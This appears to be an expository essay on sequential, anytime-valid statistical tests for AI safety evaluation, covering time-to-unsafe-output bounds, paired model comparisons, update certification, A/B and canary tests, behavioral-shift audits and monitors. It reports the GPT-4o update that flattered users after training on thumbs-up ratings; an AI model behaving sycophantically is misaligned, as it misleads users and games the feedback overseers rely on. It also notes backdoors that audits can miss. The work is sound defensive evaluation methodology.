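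Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, predict how many times a model can answer a prompt before it produces an unsafe output. Their method aims for a lower bound on this number that holds for a chosen share of new prompts, such as 90%. If each answer to a prompt has a 1% chance of being unsafe, the ideal 90% bound is 11 answers, although the first unsafe answer takes 100 answers on average.

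A regression model predicts the bound from the text of the prompt, and the evaluator checks these predictions on a separate set of prompts. If the predicted bound is 200 answers, they might collect 200 answers for only one prompt in 20 and give the result a weight of 20. They adjust the predictions until the estimated share of prompts that fail before their predicted bound is at most 10%. This works even if the answers to a prompt depend on one another, but the prompts must be independent draws from the same population.

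The guarantee is weak when weights are large. With weights of up to 20 and 10,000 checking prompts, the theorem's allowance for sampling error is about 49 percentage points at 95% confidence, so a nominal 90% bound is guaranteed only 41% coverage. Actual coverage may be much better, and in experiments with Llama 3.2 the method gave more reliable bounds than simpler alternatives. Even if coverage were exactly 90%, one prompt in ten would fail earlier than predicted, so the bound does not certify a whole model.

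### When time-based results allow early stopping

Ordinary confidence intervals for survival curves are not valid when the evaluator uses the results to decide when to stop. For example, Talokar and colleagues use bootstrap intervals, which have no coverage guarantee if an evaluator adds tasks until the result looks good. The curve itself can also be biased. If attackers abandon goals that look hopeless, the remaining goals are easier than average, and the curve makes the model look weaker than it is.

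The bounds of Davidov and colleagues hold only if the evaluator decides how many answers to collect for each prompt without looking at those answers. Collecting more because the last answer was almost harmful would invalidate the calibration. Feldman and Romano's later *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (2026) addresses dynamic budgets for multi-turn attacks.

*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) presents a method that predicts an upper bound on the steps an agent will need, and revises the bounds as tasks arrive, using feedback from the tasks it follows far enough. The guarantee covers average performance over any number of tasks fixed in advance. It does not cover an evaluator who stops when the average looks best, though they could plan ten possible stopping points and divide the allowed error between them. An upper bound also can't reassure a safety team,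 because for harmful behaviour it predicts a time by which a failure will come.

The earlier betting test on whole goals, with 50 attempts at each, does let the evaluator stop after any goal. To clear a model, the evaluator tests the null hypothesis that the attacker achieves at least 10% of the goals. Betting everything on the attacker's failure requires 29 failed goals in a row, or 1,450 attempts. Betting on a 2% success rate requires 36 failed goals if the attacker achieves none, and 55 if it achieves one. An attacker who improves during the campaign complicates the conclusion, because early failures may bring wealth to 20 before the attacker has learned how to break the model.

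## Comparing two models on the same prompts

To test whether a new version of a chatbot is safer than the old one, a developer can give both versions the same randomly drawn prompts and have a judge score every output. Here is an invented result for 1,000 prompts.

| | New model harmful | New model harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Old model harmful | 60 | 30 |
| Old model harmless | 10 | 900 |

The old model's harm rate is 9% and the new model's is 7%. The 60 prompts on which both models fail add equally to both rates, and the 900 on which neither fails add nothing, so the whole difference comes from the 40 discordant pairs. In general,

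new harm rate − old harm rate = P(only the new model fails) − P(only the old model fails).

If the models are equally safe, the two probabilities on the right are equal, and each discordant pair is a fair coin toss. Quinn McNemar based a fixed-sample test on this fact in 1947. His test gives a p-value of 0.002 for the 30 and 10 discordant pairs in the table. An evaluator who ignored the pairing and compared 90 harmful outputs with 70 would get a p-value of 0.10.

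Pairing helps because models tend to fail on the same prompts. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared five open models on four public capability benchmarks. Across 40 comparisons, the usual formula for unpaired data required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired formula.

### Betting on discordant pairs

To turn this into an anytime-valid test, the evaluator bets a fraction λ of their wealth on the new model winning each discordant pair, meaning that only the old model fails. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + λ and a loss multiplies it by 1 − λ. Prompts on which the models agree leave it unchanged. If the new model wins discordant pairs with probability q, the average multiplier is

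q(1 + λ) + (1 − q)(1 − λ) = 1 + λ(2q − 1).

This is at most 1 whenever q is at most one half, so the bet tests the null hypothesis that the new model is no safer than the old one. With λ = 0.5, seven straight wins bring the evaluator's wealth to about $17. An eighth brings it to about $26, which is enough to reject the null at the 5% level. The 30 wins and 10 losses in the example would leave the evaluator with about $187.

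A stake of one half is too large for small differences. Suppose the new model wins 60% of discordant pairs. Average wealth then rises by 10% per pair, but the expected logarithm of wealth, which Kelly's rule maximises, is negative:

0.6 × ln 1.5 + 0.4 × ln 0.5 ≈ −0.034.

Typical wealth therefore shrinks by about 3% per discordant pair, and the test rejects in fewer than half of such comparisons, however long they run. At this stake, the new model has to win about 63% of discordant pairs to keep typical wealth from shrinking. The table shows roughly how many discordant pairs it takes for wealth to reach 20.

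| Share of discordant pairs won | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 21 |
| 75% | 23 | 37 |
| 65% | 143 | 74 |
| 60% | typically never | 149 |

These are discordant pairs, so the test needs many more prompts than pairs. If the models disagree on 5% of prompts, winning 60% of those disagreements corresponds to a difference of one percentage point, and collecting 149 discordant pairs takes about 3,000 prompts.

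The best stake is 2q − 1, but nobody knows q beforehand, so Kotawala spreads the starting dollar evenly over 98 possible win shares, from 1% to 99% excluding 50%. In simulations based on two real pairs of models, this test used 1.84 to 2.32 times as many questions on average as a fixed-sample test with 80% power.

That loss may be small compared with the loss from a badly chosen stake. On the 12,032 questions of the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Kotawala counted 1,680 that only the model Reflection-70B answered correctly and 1,454 that only Arcee-Blitz did. A stake of 0.2 on Reflection would have turned one dollar into about a hundred-millionth of a dollar, and a stake of 0.5 would have left an amount with more than 140 zeros after the decimal point. The spread bet would have ended at about $79. Kotawala nevertheless uses a stricter standard and classes this pair as unresolved under continuous monitoring,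 because a new test would need about 12,400 questions, more than the benchmark contains, to detect a gap of this size 80% of the time.

If two models disagree on too few prompts, no choice of stake can produce strong evidence. Gao's *Deadline-Valid Replay* compares ways of running a model under a time limit, such as answering at once or sampling several answers first. The method replays recorded outputs, counts an answer only if it is correct and arrives before the deadline, and applies a paired betting test. The largest e-value in the study was 3.675, from three discordant prompts out of 120. Staking everything on each of the three and winning them all would have given an e-value of only 8, and reaching 20 takes at least five discordant prompts.

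### Better, worse, or no worse than a tolerance

The developer has to choose the null hypothesis according to the claim they want to make.

| Claim | Null hypothesis to reject |
|---|---|
| The new model is safer | Its harm rate is at least as high as the old model's |
| The new model is less safe | Its harm rate is at most as high as the old model's |
| The new model is no worse than a tolerance ε | Its harm rate is higher by ε or more |

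A safety patch should have to pass the test in the first row, because its purpose is to make the model safer. The second row suits an alarm that stops a rollout. Most releases have other aims, such as better coding or lower cost, and the developer only needs to show that safety has not fallen by more than a small amount. These releases should use the third null, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test.

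A developer can run the second and third tests side by side, each at the full 5%, as with the two nulls in an adaptive audit. However, both tests can correctly reject their nulls. If the new model is 0.4 points worse and the tolerance is one point, it is both "less safe" and "within tolerance", so the developer should decide beforehand which verdict takes priority.

To bet against the third null, let D be 1 if only the new model fails, −1 if only the old one fails, and 0 if they agree. The evaluator multiplies wealth by

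1 + λ(ε − D).

This is a version of the betting formula in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026), which multiplies 1 + λD over the observed differences. If the true difference is ε or more, the average multiplier is at most 1. With a tolerance of one percentage point and λ = 0.25, a prompt on which the models agree multiplies wealth by 1.0025, a failure by the old model alone multiplies it by 1.25, and a failure by the new model alone multiplies it by 0.75.

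Each agreement is now slight evidence against a difference of a full percentage point. With the largest possible stake, 299 prompts without a disagreement are enough to reject, the same number needed to show a harm rate below 1%. But that stake reduces the e-value to zero the first time only the new model fails. If the two models are equally safe and disagree on 4% of prompts, λ = 0.25 is close to the best stake, and the test takes about 2,500 prompts on average.

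Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the fixed-sample version. With a disagreement rate d and a margin m, 80% power at the 5% level requires

n = (1.64 + 0.84)² × d / m²

prompts if the models are truly equal. For d = 4% and m = 1% this is about 2,470. A betting test with λ = 0.25 will have stopped by then in roughly 60% of cases. Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts. Singh also uses the formula for claims that two models are equivalent in both directions, where the same number of prompts gives only about 60% power.

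Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original and found none with a numerical margin set in advance. Models with similar scores can also fail on different questions. Across 1,707 comparisons on public benchmarks, the share of questions on which one model was right and the other wrong was typically about five times the difference in accuracy. In 128 of the 145 comparisons with identical accuracies, the two models still got different questions right. An unchanged harm rate may therefore mean that new failures, which nobody has examined, have replaced old ones.

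### How to choose the tolerance

Testers have to set the tolerance before they see the results. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) allows compressed coding models to solve up to three percentage points fewer tasks, but discloses that this tolerance was set after the data were collected. Two of its adjusted p-values are 0.051, so both comparisons would have passed with a slightly wider tolerance.

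A tolerance in percentage points can also be far too generous for rare harms. If the old model's harm rate is 0.1%, a one-point tolerance accepts a new model that is almost eleven times as harmful. The developer can set a ratio instead. To refute the claim that the new model is at least 1.5 times as harmful, the evaluator can multiply wealth by

1 + λ(1.5 × old score − new score),

where a score is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. The average multiplier is again at most 1 if the claim is true. Prompts on which neither model fails no longer change wealth, so the test must wait for actual harms, and rare harms will make it slow.

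Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that evaluators should stop testing against a fixed margin, because hardly anyone can justify a particular one. They propose reporting the smallest margin that the data support, which is in effect an upper confidence limit for the difference. If that limit is 0.8 points, a reader who accepts a margin of one point can conclude that the models are equivalent, while a reader who insists on half a point cannot. With e-values, the reader can choose the confidence level after seeing the results as well, but the error guarantee then holds only on average over the levels chosen.

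Critics of this approach object that the reported margin passes its own test by construction. Koobs and Koning reply that the upper limit helps people make decisions, whether or not it counts as a test. I think they are right that the limit should be published. For the release decision, though, fixing a tolerance in advance prevents a developer under pressure from deciding afterwards that 0.8 points is fine.

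### "Keep it if the score went up"

Some AI agents improve themselves by repeatedly editing their own instructions and keeping each edit that raises their score on a small set of test problems. After hundreds of edits, an agent following this greedy rule will have kept many that raised its score only by chance. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) replaces the rule with the paired betting test. The agent runs each edited version on the same problems as its current version, bets with λ = 0.5, and accepts the edit only if wealth reaches 20.

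The main experiment used two small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. ZayxShawn gave each agent one damaging instruction, so that removing it would be a large, real improvement among many useless edits. The agent always tested edits on the same 40 problems, and ZayxShawn used 120 separate problems to check whether each accepted edit had really helped. The results are averages over five random seeds.

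| Model | Rule | Edits accepted per run | Accepted edits that did not help | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Keep if the score rose | 3.4 | 42% | +57 points |
| 1.5 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | +57 points |
| 3 billion | Keep if the score rose | 3.0 | 30% | +54 points |
| 3 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | +74 points |

PACE found the real improvement every time and accepted nothing else. Its 20-point lead over the greedy rule with the larger model is within the noise of five seeds, since the greedy rule's result varied by 30 points from seed to seed. An ordinary paired test with a fixed sample size did as well as PACE on every measure in the table, so most of the benefit comes from requiring significant evidence at all. By stopping early, PACE used about 18% fewer evaluations than the greedy rule.

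A second experiment, with only three seeds, removed the planted instruction and sampled the agents' answers at random. This made the scores noisy and left no large improvement to find. The greedy rule accepted between 13 and 21 edits per run, of which 72% to 100% did not help, and the smallest agent (0.5 billion parameters) lost about five points of accuracy. PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run.

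PACE rejects so many edits partly because it requires a very large lead. With λ = 0.5, an edit needs at least eight more wins than losses, which on 40 problems is a lead of 20 percentage points. ZayxShawn also tested a milder damaging instruction, whose removal was worth about 18 points. PACE gained only 14 points on average, while the greedy rule gained all 18 but made some false acceptances. Few safety patches would reduce a harm rate by 20 points, so a safety team that copied these settings would reject nearly every patch.

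The 5% limit applies to each edit separately, so an agent that tests 100 useless edits may still accept five of them on average. Controlling errors over a whole series of updates needs further methods. Reusing the same 40 problems can also tailor the agent's instructions to them, because the agent keeps the edits that do well there. A later edit may then be truly better on those problems but no better on any others. ZayxShawn does not claim a guarantee against this. All the experiments tested prompt edits for one family of small models on mathematics and science questions, so how the method would perform on harm rates is still unknown.

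### Certifying an update with few labels or none

The paired test needs a score for every output on which the two models might differ, and human scores are expensive. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) presents DISCERN, a method that avoids many of these scores. It is meant for models that choose from a set of possible answers, such as a filter that allows or blocks a message.

If both versions of the filter make the same choice, they are both right or both wrong, whatever the correct answer is. The error rates can therefore differ only through the inputs on which the two versions disagree:

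|Δ| ≤ Bρ.

Here Δ is the new version's average loss minus the old version's, ρ is the share of inputs on which they disagree, and B is the largest possible loss on one input, which is 1 if each answer is scored as right or wrong. For example, the error rates of two filters that disagree on 0.4% of messages can differ by at most 0.4 percentage points. The developer can measure ρ by running both versions on ordinary traffic, without knowing the correct answers.

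DISCERN's first tier does this. It keeps a confidence sequence for ρ and certifies the update without any labels once the upper limit of Bρ falls below the tolerance. If the versions disagree too often for that, the second tier asks people to label a random selection of the disagreements and weights each label by the inverse of its selection probability. A judge model may guide the selection, much as the surrogate does in CELEUS, but nobody may choose a case because of its outcome. For example, adding cases to the queue after users complain about them would break the guarantee.

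The saving in labels follows from a coin-tossing argument. Suppose the versions disagree on 10% of inputs and the tolerance is one point. If the new version is exactly one point worse, and one of the two is right in every disagreement, it loses 55% of the disagreements and wins 45%. The evaluator then has to tell a 55% coin from a fair one, which takes a number of labels proportional to 1/0.1², or 100. In general the coin's bias is ε/ρ, so the number of labels grows like

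ρ²/ε².

An evaluator who labels random inputs without first checking whether the models disagree finds a useful one only one time in ten, and so needs ten times as many labels, a number proportional to ρ/ε². Balachandran proves that no sequential method with the same guarantee can improve on the smaller rate by more than a constant factor, and that DISCERN achieves that rate up to logarithmic factors.

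In the main tests, with a tolerance of one point, DISCERN certified 56% of 1,672 acceptable updates without any labels. For the 163 whose disagreement rate was above 1%, it needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling every input. It also raised an alarm within 5,000 inputs for 98.6% of the updates that lowered accuracy by at least two points, and raised none for harmless updates.

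The confidence sequence missed the true difference in one of 4,290 runs, or 0.0002, although the guarantee allows 5%. This large margin shows that the intervals are wider than necessary, and Balachandran acknowledges that the label counts could be lower. Most updates in these tests were also small changes to simple classifiers, and many of the updates hardly altered any decisions. Fine-tuned language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters disagreed more often, and the sequence missed the true difference in three of their 140 runs, or about 2%, which is still below 5%.

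### Updates that are meant to change behaviour

The label-free tier cannot certify an update that is supposed to change many decisions, because the disagreement rate will be high even if every change is an improvement. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) has the developer declare, before training, which inputs the update should affect. The evaluator then tests whether decisions on other inputs changed more often than a stated tolerance. For example, a patch for questions about weapons should not change answers about cooking.

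This comparison needs no labels. It reuses the earlier bet on clean prompts, with changed decisions in place of harmful outputs. If no decision outside the region changes, a test at a tolerance of 2% can finish after 172 inputs. A confidence sequence, which doesn't require choosing a tolerance in advance, needs 451 inputs.

Ordinary fine-tuning failed this test badly. When Usama and Qadir fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions, it changed 9.9% of its decisions on other subjects. Its accuracy on those subjects rose by only 1.1 points, so an accuracy test would have missed most of these changes. When they also trained the model to preserve its old decisions on other multiple-choice prompts, it changed only 1.4% of them, and the update passed at a tolerance of 5% after 650 inputs. A pass limits how much an update has changed elsewhere, but the developer still needs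 labels to test whether the intended changes are good.

### Why chatbot answers fall outside the guarantee

DISCERN's bound requires identical outputs to always receive identical scores, and outputs to often be identical. Two chatbots almost never write the same reply word for word, so ρ is close to 100% and the bound only limits the difference between their harm rates to at most 100 percentage points. Balachandran excludes open-ended text scored by a judge, which rules out most comparisons of chatbot safety.

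Even if two replies count as the same whenever they have the same meaning, two runs of an unchanged model can differ far more often than any reasonable tolerance allows. Usama and Qadir ran a model twice on open-ended chat prompts, grouping the prompts differently for processing. The different grouping altered tiny rounding errors in the computation, which changed the substance of 11% to 21% of the replies.

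Balachandran extends the bound to losses that depend smoothly on a numerical output, such as a filter's confidence score. If changing the output by one unit can change the loss by at most L, the two models' average losses can differ by at most L times the average distance between their outputs. Text has no such distance, since inserting the word "not" can turn a safe instruction into a dangerous one.

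The developer can also compare the judge's verdicts instead of the replies. Let d be the share of prompts on which the judge gives the two models different verdicts, and m the share on which it gives them the same verdict although careful human reviewers would not. The true harm rates can then differ by at most d + m. The developer can measure d without human labels, but measuring m requires them. Showing that m is below 1% takes at least 299 pairs of replies with human verdicts on both. But 299 pairs on which the reviewers found no difference would be enough to certify the update at a one-point tolerance without the judge. The judge therefore saves labels only if the developer has a reliable limit on m from earlier comparisons and good reason to think it still holds for the new model.

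A developer can still use the judge's verdicts to decide where human labels are most useful, as CELEUS does with its surrogate, or they can apply the paired betting test to the judge's verdicts on every prompt. That test keeps its 5% limit for open-ended text, but its conclusion is about which model this judge scores as harmful less often.

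## Live A/B tests and monitoring after release

In a live A/B test, each user sees only one version of a chatbot, so the developer can't compare two answers to the same prompt. Users also arrive at all hours, and some come back many times. Web companies dealt with these problems years before chatbot developers, and some adopted always-valid methods because people kept checking the results while tests were still running.

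### The mixture test

Johari and colleagues wanted to keep the familiar dashboard and change only its p-value. In January 2015, a large commercial platform switched to their version of the mixture sequential probability ratio test, which Robbins had introduced in 1970.

This test is another mixture of bets. The analyst spreads the starting dollar over many possible differences θ between the two groups, following a distribution H. Wealth after n observations is then the average likelihood ratio:

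Λₙ = ∫ [f_θ(data) / f₀(data)] dH(θ).

With yes/no outcomes, the null hypothesis allows any shared rate, which makes the exact ratio awkward to compute. Johari and colleagues therefore treat the observed difference D as normally distributed with an estimated variance V. If H is a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ, the integral becomes

Λₙ = √[V / (V + τ²)] × exp{τ²D² / [2V(V + τ²)]}.

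Suppose a judge scores 20,000 responses from each version, one per user, and finds 100 harmful responses from the old version and 140 from the new one. The difference is 0.2 percentage points. If τ is also 0.2 points, Λ is about 6.7, so the test continues, even though an ordinary p-value would be 0.01. If the rates stay the same, Λ passes 20 after about 27,500 responses per version.

The choice of τ had little effect in simulations by Johari and colleagues, where a mixing variance that was wrong by a factor of ten lengthened the average test by less than 5%. They also compared their test with fixed-sample tests on more than 40,000 past experiments. It sometimes needed two to three times as many observations as a fixed-sample test planned for exactly the difference that the experiment later showed, which no analyst knows in advance. When the planned difference was off by 30% or 50%, the sequential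 test was typically much shorter.

Adobe later took a similar approach. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a service that gives clients confidence sequences based on large-sample approximations. These approximations are a problem for safety measures because they need many harmful responses in both groups, not just many users.

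### Canary tests at Netflix

Before a full release, software engineers often run a canary test, in which a small random group of users gets the new version and a similar group gets a copy of the old one. Netflix used to analyse the results with fixed-sample tests, but developers ran those tests repeatedly to catch problems early. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) replaced the fixed-sample tests with anytime-valid ones.

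One of their measures is the delay before a video starts. The null hypothesis is that the new version does not lengthen delays, so only a change for the worse can trigger an alarm. They compare the whole distribution of delays because a few very long ones can drive users away even if the average barely changes. The test puts an anytime-valid band around each version's distribution and raises an alarm when the bands separate in the direction of longer delays. If the bands show that any increase in delays is smaller than a chosen tolerance, the test ends and the release can go ahead.

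In one canary test, this method detected longer delays after about 65 seconds at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In another, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the old approach would have taken 30 minutes or more. They chose to present these two successes, which show the method's speed but give little evidence of how often it misses a problem.

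A chatbot's harmfulness scores can also stay stable on average while extreme answers become more common. But the bands are weak at detecting changes in rare events because they are equally wide everywhere. Suppose the share of extremely harmful answers rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. With the formula that Lindon and colleagues use, detecting this would take about 330,000 answers per version at α = 5%. A test that counts only the extreme answers would typically need fewer than 1,000.

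### Counting harm reports

*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) provides an anytime-valid test for multinomial counts. It suits user reports of harmful responses because the developer needs to know only which version produced each reported response, not how many responses were harmless.

If a share ρ of users has the new version, and that version produces reports at r times the old version's rate, the probability that the next report comes from the new version is

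ρr / (ρr + 1 − ρ).

If the versions are equally prone to reports, r is 1 and the probability is ρ. Reports may surge at weekends or after a news story, but a surge that affects both versions equally cancels out of the formula.

A developer who is looking for harm can bet only on values above ρ. With equal groups, spreading the dollar evenly over all values from 50% to 100% gives a wealth of

W = 2^(a + b + 1) × ∫ s^a (1 − s)^b ds, with s running from ½ to 1,

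after a reports from the new version and b from the old one. Twelve reports against two bring wealth to about 24, enough to stop the rollout at α = 5%. If only 5% of users have the new version, four of the first 12 reports are enough, because the same kind of bet then yields about $39.

Lindon and Malek tried the method on sign-ups at a streaming company. When they assumed constant sign-up rates, the confidence sequence eventually excluded every possible rate, a sign that the rates were changing. They then assumed only that the ratio between the versions' rates was constant. This removed the problem, and the test found a winner in about one week instead of nine.

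Detecting an increase in a rare harm still takes a lot of traffic. Suppose the old version produces disallowed self-harm content at GPT-5.4's rate of 3.7 per 100,000 responses, and users report every case. If the new version doubles that rate, the test typically needs about 76 reports across both versions, which takes about 680,000 responses per version. A fivefold increase takes about 17 reports, or 77,000 responses per version. If users report only one case in ten, the test needs ten times as many responses.

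The same test can also detect faults in the experiment itself. If a logging error drops conversations that crashed or hit a filter, the version with more such conversations may look safer than it is. Lindon and Malek use the test to compare the number of users recorded in each group with the planned split, which can expose a problem while there is still time to fix it.

### Repeat users and late labels

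One annoyed user can distort a count of reports. If that user has the new version and reports eight responses before anyone else reports anything, wealth reaches about $57 and the rollout stops.

The remedy is to assign versions by user, not by conversation, and to count only each user's first report. If the version makes no difference to who reports or when, each reporting user's version is an independent coin toss, so the bet is fair even when reports arrive in clusters. The test then compares the share of users who report harm, so it could miss a version that harms the same few people much more often. The developer may therefore also want a severity score for each user.

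Labels that arrive late cause a different problem. Lindon and Malek point out that an analyst can count a missing sign-up as a failure only after a waiting period, and that the length of the wait can affect the result. Harm reports can also take days to arrive, so both groups should start at the same time. Otherwise, the older version has had longer to collect reports.

Delays in human review can also distort an estimate of the harm rate. Suppose reviewers confirm obvious harms within an hour but take a day to clear other responses. Nearly all the first verdicts will be "harmful", and a bet against "the harm rate is at most 1%" will win even if the model meets the limit. To avoid this, the evaluator can bet on responses in the order they were sampled and wait for each verdict. They can also set a deadline and count a response as harmful only if reviewers confirm the harm by then. This can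 delay an alarm but can't create a false one if the reviewers' verdicts are correct.

### Stopping sooner for harm than for benefit

The developer can require weaker evidence of harm than of benefit, because a false alarm about harm usually causes only a delay, while a false claim of benefit can result in everyone getting a bad version.

Suppose one in 1,000 users of the old version reports harm. A developer who accepts a 10% false-alarm rate for harm can stop when wealth reaches 10. If the new version doubles the report rate, reaching 10 typically takes about 62 reports, or 21,000 users per version. To claim an improvement, the same developer might require a wealth of 100. If the new version halves the report rate, reaching 100 takes about 108 reports, or 72,000 users per version.

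This asymmetry suits ordinary product updates. Delaying an urgent safety fix is harmful, so the developer may reasonably accept weaker evidence of benefit. In both cases, the metric has to capture the harm in question.

### What the GPT-4o test measured

OpenAI says that its small live tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses shown side by side, and usage patterns. In these tests, the few users who tried the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 seemed to like it. OpenAI decided to launch the update based on those positive signals. Some expert testers had worried about the model's tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for it.

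The test result was probably not a false positive. The natural null hypothesis is that users like the new version no better than the old one. Flattered users may well have liked the new version better, at least for a while, and if they did, the test was right to reject the null. An anytime-valid test would also have rejected it, and stopping early might have brought the release forward.

The ratings were also a poor independent check because the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in training. A model trained to earn good ratings would be expected to do well in a test that counts them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

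Measuring sycophancy directly might have needed very little data. If a judge had found it in 5% of the old version's responses and 10% of the new version's, the count test would typically have needed about 500 responses from each. But someone had to think to measure it, and the testers' unease was the best available clue. OpenAI has since promised to block launches based on such qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. I think it's right for people to notice a problem first and then use a sequential test to check how common it is.

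### Testing whether a model's behaviour has shifted

After a full release there is no longer a control group, but an auditor can still send prompts to the current model and to a saved version. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a betting test for this comparison. A developer could use it to check for side effects of fine-tuning, and a regulator could check whether a deployed model still behaves like the certified one.

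Both models answer each prompt, and a scoring program gives each answer a number from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. Call the saved model's score b and the current model's score b′. The auditor multiplies wealth by

[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / exp(ε),

where φ is a small neural network and ε is the tolerance. The network learns from earlier prompts which scores are typical of the saved model, and its output always stays between −½ and ½. For instance, if it gives 0.3 to a mild answer and −0.3 to a toxic one, a mild answer from the saved model and a toxic one from the current model multiply wealth by 1.6 before the division.

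Richter and colleagues measure the distance between the two models as the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any allowed network can achieve. If this distance is at most ε, the multiplier's numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which never exceeds its denominator, exp(ε). The average multiplier is therefore at most 1, and Ville's inequality applies. However, at ε = 0.0038, dividing by exp(ε) at each prompt would by itself shrink wealth by a factor of about 45 over 1,000 prompts.

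In the first experiments, the researchers set the tolerance to zero. They fine-tuned three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to remove their safety training, saving ten versions of each. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts for larger changes. When they compared each original model with itself, using new random seeds, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts.

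They then fine-tuned five versions of Llama 3, each on a different group of ordinary tasks, and set a small tolerance equal to the estimated effect of changing the model's sampling settings. The test detected the change in all five versions every time, within 4,000 prompts. One version, trained on tasks that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, had become more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. With much larger tolerances, the test stopped detecting the changes, as it should.

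For one fine-tuned model, however, three of 24 tests raised an alarm at tolerances that should have permitted the change. At a true false-alarm rate of 5%, three or more alarms in 24 tests would occur about 12% of the time, so the result could easily be due to chance. It could also reflect an error in the estimated distance, which the researchers used to decide which alarms were false.

Detection was fastest in a translation test, where about 100 samples were nearly always enough to distinguish Llama 3 from Aya-23-8B, a model specialised in many languages. Aya was the better translator, but the test checks only whether the distribution of scores changed, so an auditor who gets an alarm still has to find out whether the model improved or deteriorated. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test can miss very isolated changes, such as a backdoor that ordinary prompts never trigger.

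### Monitors that never stop

Unlike an audit, monitoring a released model may continue for years, and repeating an ordinary test throughout can cause too many false alarms. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulated streams of evaluation scores and compared recent scores with a baseline after every observation, using a 5% cut-off. The test gave false alarms in 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another.

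A single e-process would avoid this, but its wealth shrinks over a long healthy period, as in the adaptive audit. With the earlier bet on a harm rate of 5% against a limit of 1%, wealth falls to about $2 × 10⁻¹¹ after 1,000 prompts with ten harms. If the harm rate then jumps to 5%, wealth takes about 670 more prompts to reach $20. If the jump comes after 10,000 prompts at the 1% rate, it takes about 6,000 more.

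A monitor has to keep making new bets to react quickly to a change, however late it comes. Some of these bets will eventually succeed by luck, so a monitor that runs indefinitely is practically certain to raise a false alarm. The useful measure is therefore the average run length, which is the average time until a false alarm when nothing has changed.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, show how to control this average with bets. An e-detector is a nonnegative running statistic M that satisfies

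E[M at time τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every stopping time τ if no change has occurred. One way to build it is to start a new one-dollar e-process at every observation and add up all the wealth. If L is the latest multiplier, the total follows the Shiryaev–Roberts rule

Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1).

The gambler has put in τ dollars by time τ and can't expect to have more than that. If the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1,000, M is at least 1,000 at the alarm, so the average run length is at least 1,000 observations. The adaptive audit, which split a single dollar, instead limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

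The other classical rule, CUSUM, keeps only the best of the bets:

Mₙ = Lₙ × max(Mₙ₋₁, 1).

The CUSUM total is never larger than the Shiryaev–Roberts total, so the same threshold gives at least the same average run length. In the harm-rate example, CUSUM with a threshold of 1,000 detects a jump to 5% about 167 prompts after it happens, whether the model had behaved well for a day or a year before the jump.

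Making false alarms rarer adds surprisingly little delay to detection. Suppose a judge scores 1,000 responses a day and the safety team wants at most one false alarm a year on average. The threshold is then 365,000, but detection typically takes about 310 responses, less than a third of a day's sample. A false alarm can still come early. If false alarms come at random times, the chance of one in the first month is about 8%. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) covers controlling false alarms both by average run length and by probability.

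The size of a future change is unknown, so the team can average several e-detectors tuned to different harm rates, and the average is still an e-detector. Shin and colleagues' method does not require independent observations or a full model of normal behaviour. They applied it to the points difference in each Cleveland Cavaliers basketball game. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the detector signalled an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

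### Watching a single agent run

A run by one AI agent has an end, so an ordinary false-alarm rate makes sense for it. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to score each step and tries to stop runs heading for a wrong answer. The null hypothesis is that the run will succeed. A classifier trained on past runs estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one.

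Because this ratio is only an estimate, it may not be an e-process, and the usual threshold of 1/α might not be safe. They therefore take a separate set of successful runs, record the ratio's highest value in each, and choose a threshold that few of those values exceed. They need at least 59 successful runs to limit false alarms to 5% with 95% confidence. On one dataset, the method kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens.

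A safety team could use safe and unsafe runs instead of successful and failing ones, if new runs resemble the old ones. It should still plan for false alarms, since an agent that completes 1,000 safe runs a day could cause 50 of them a day at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

### Comparing new data with earlier data

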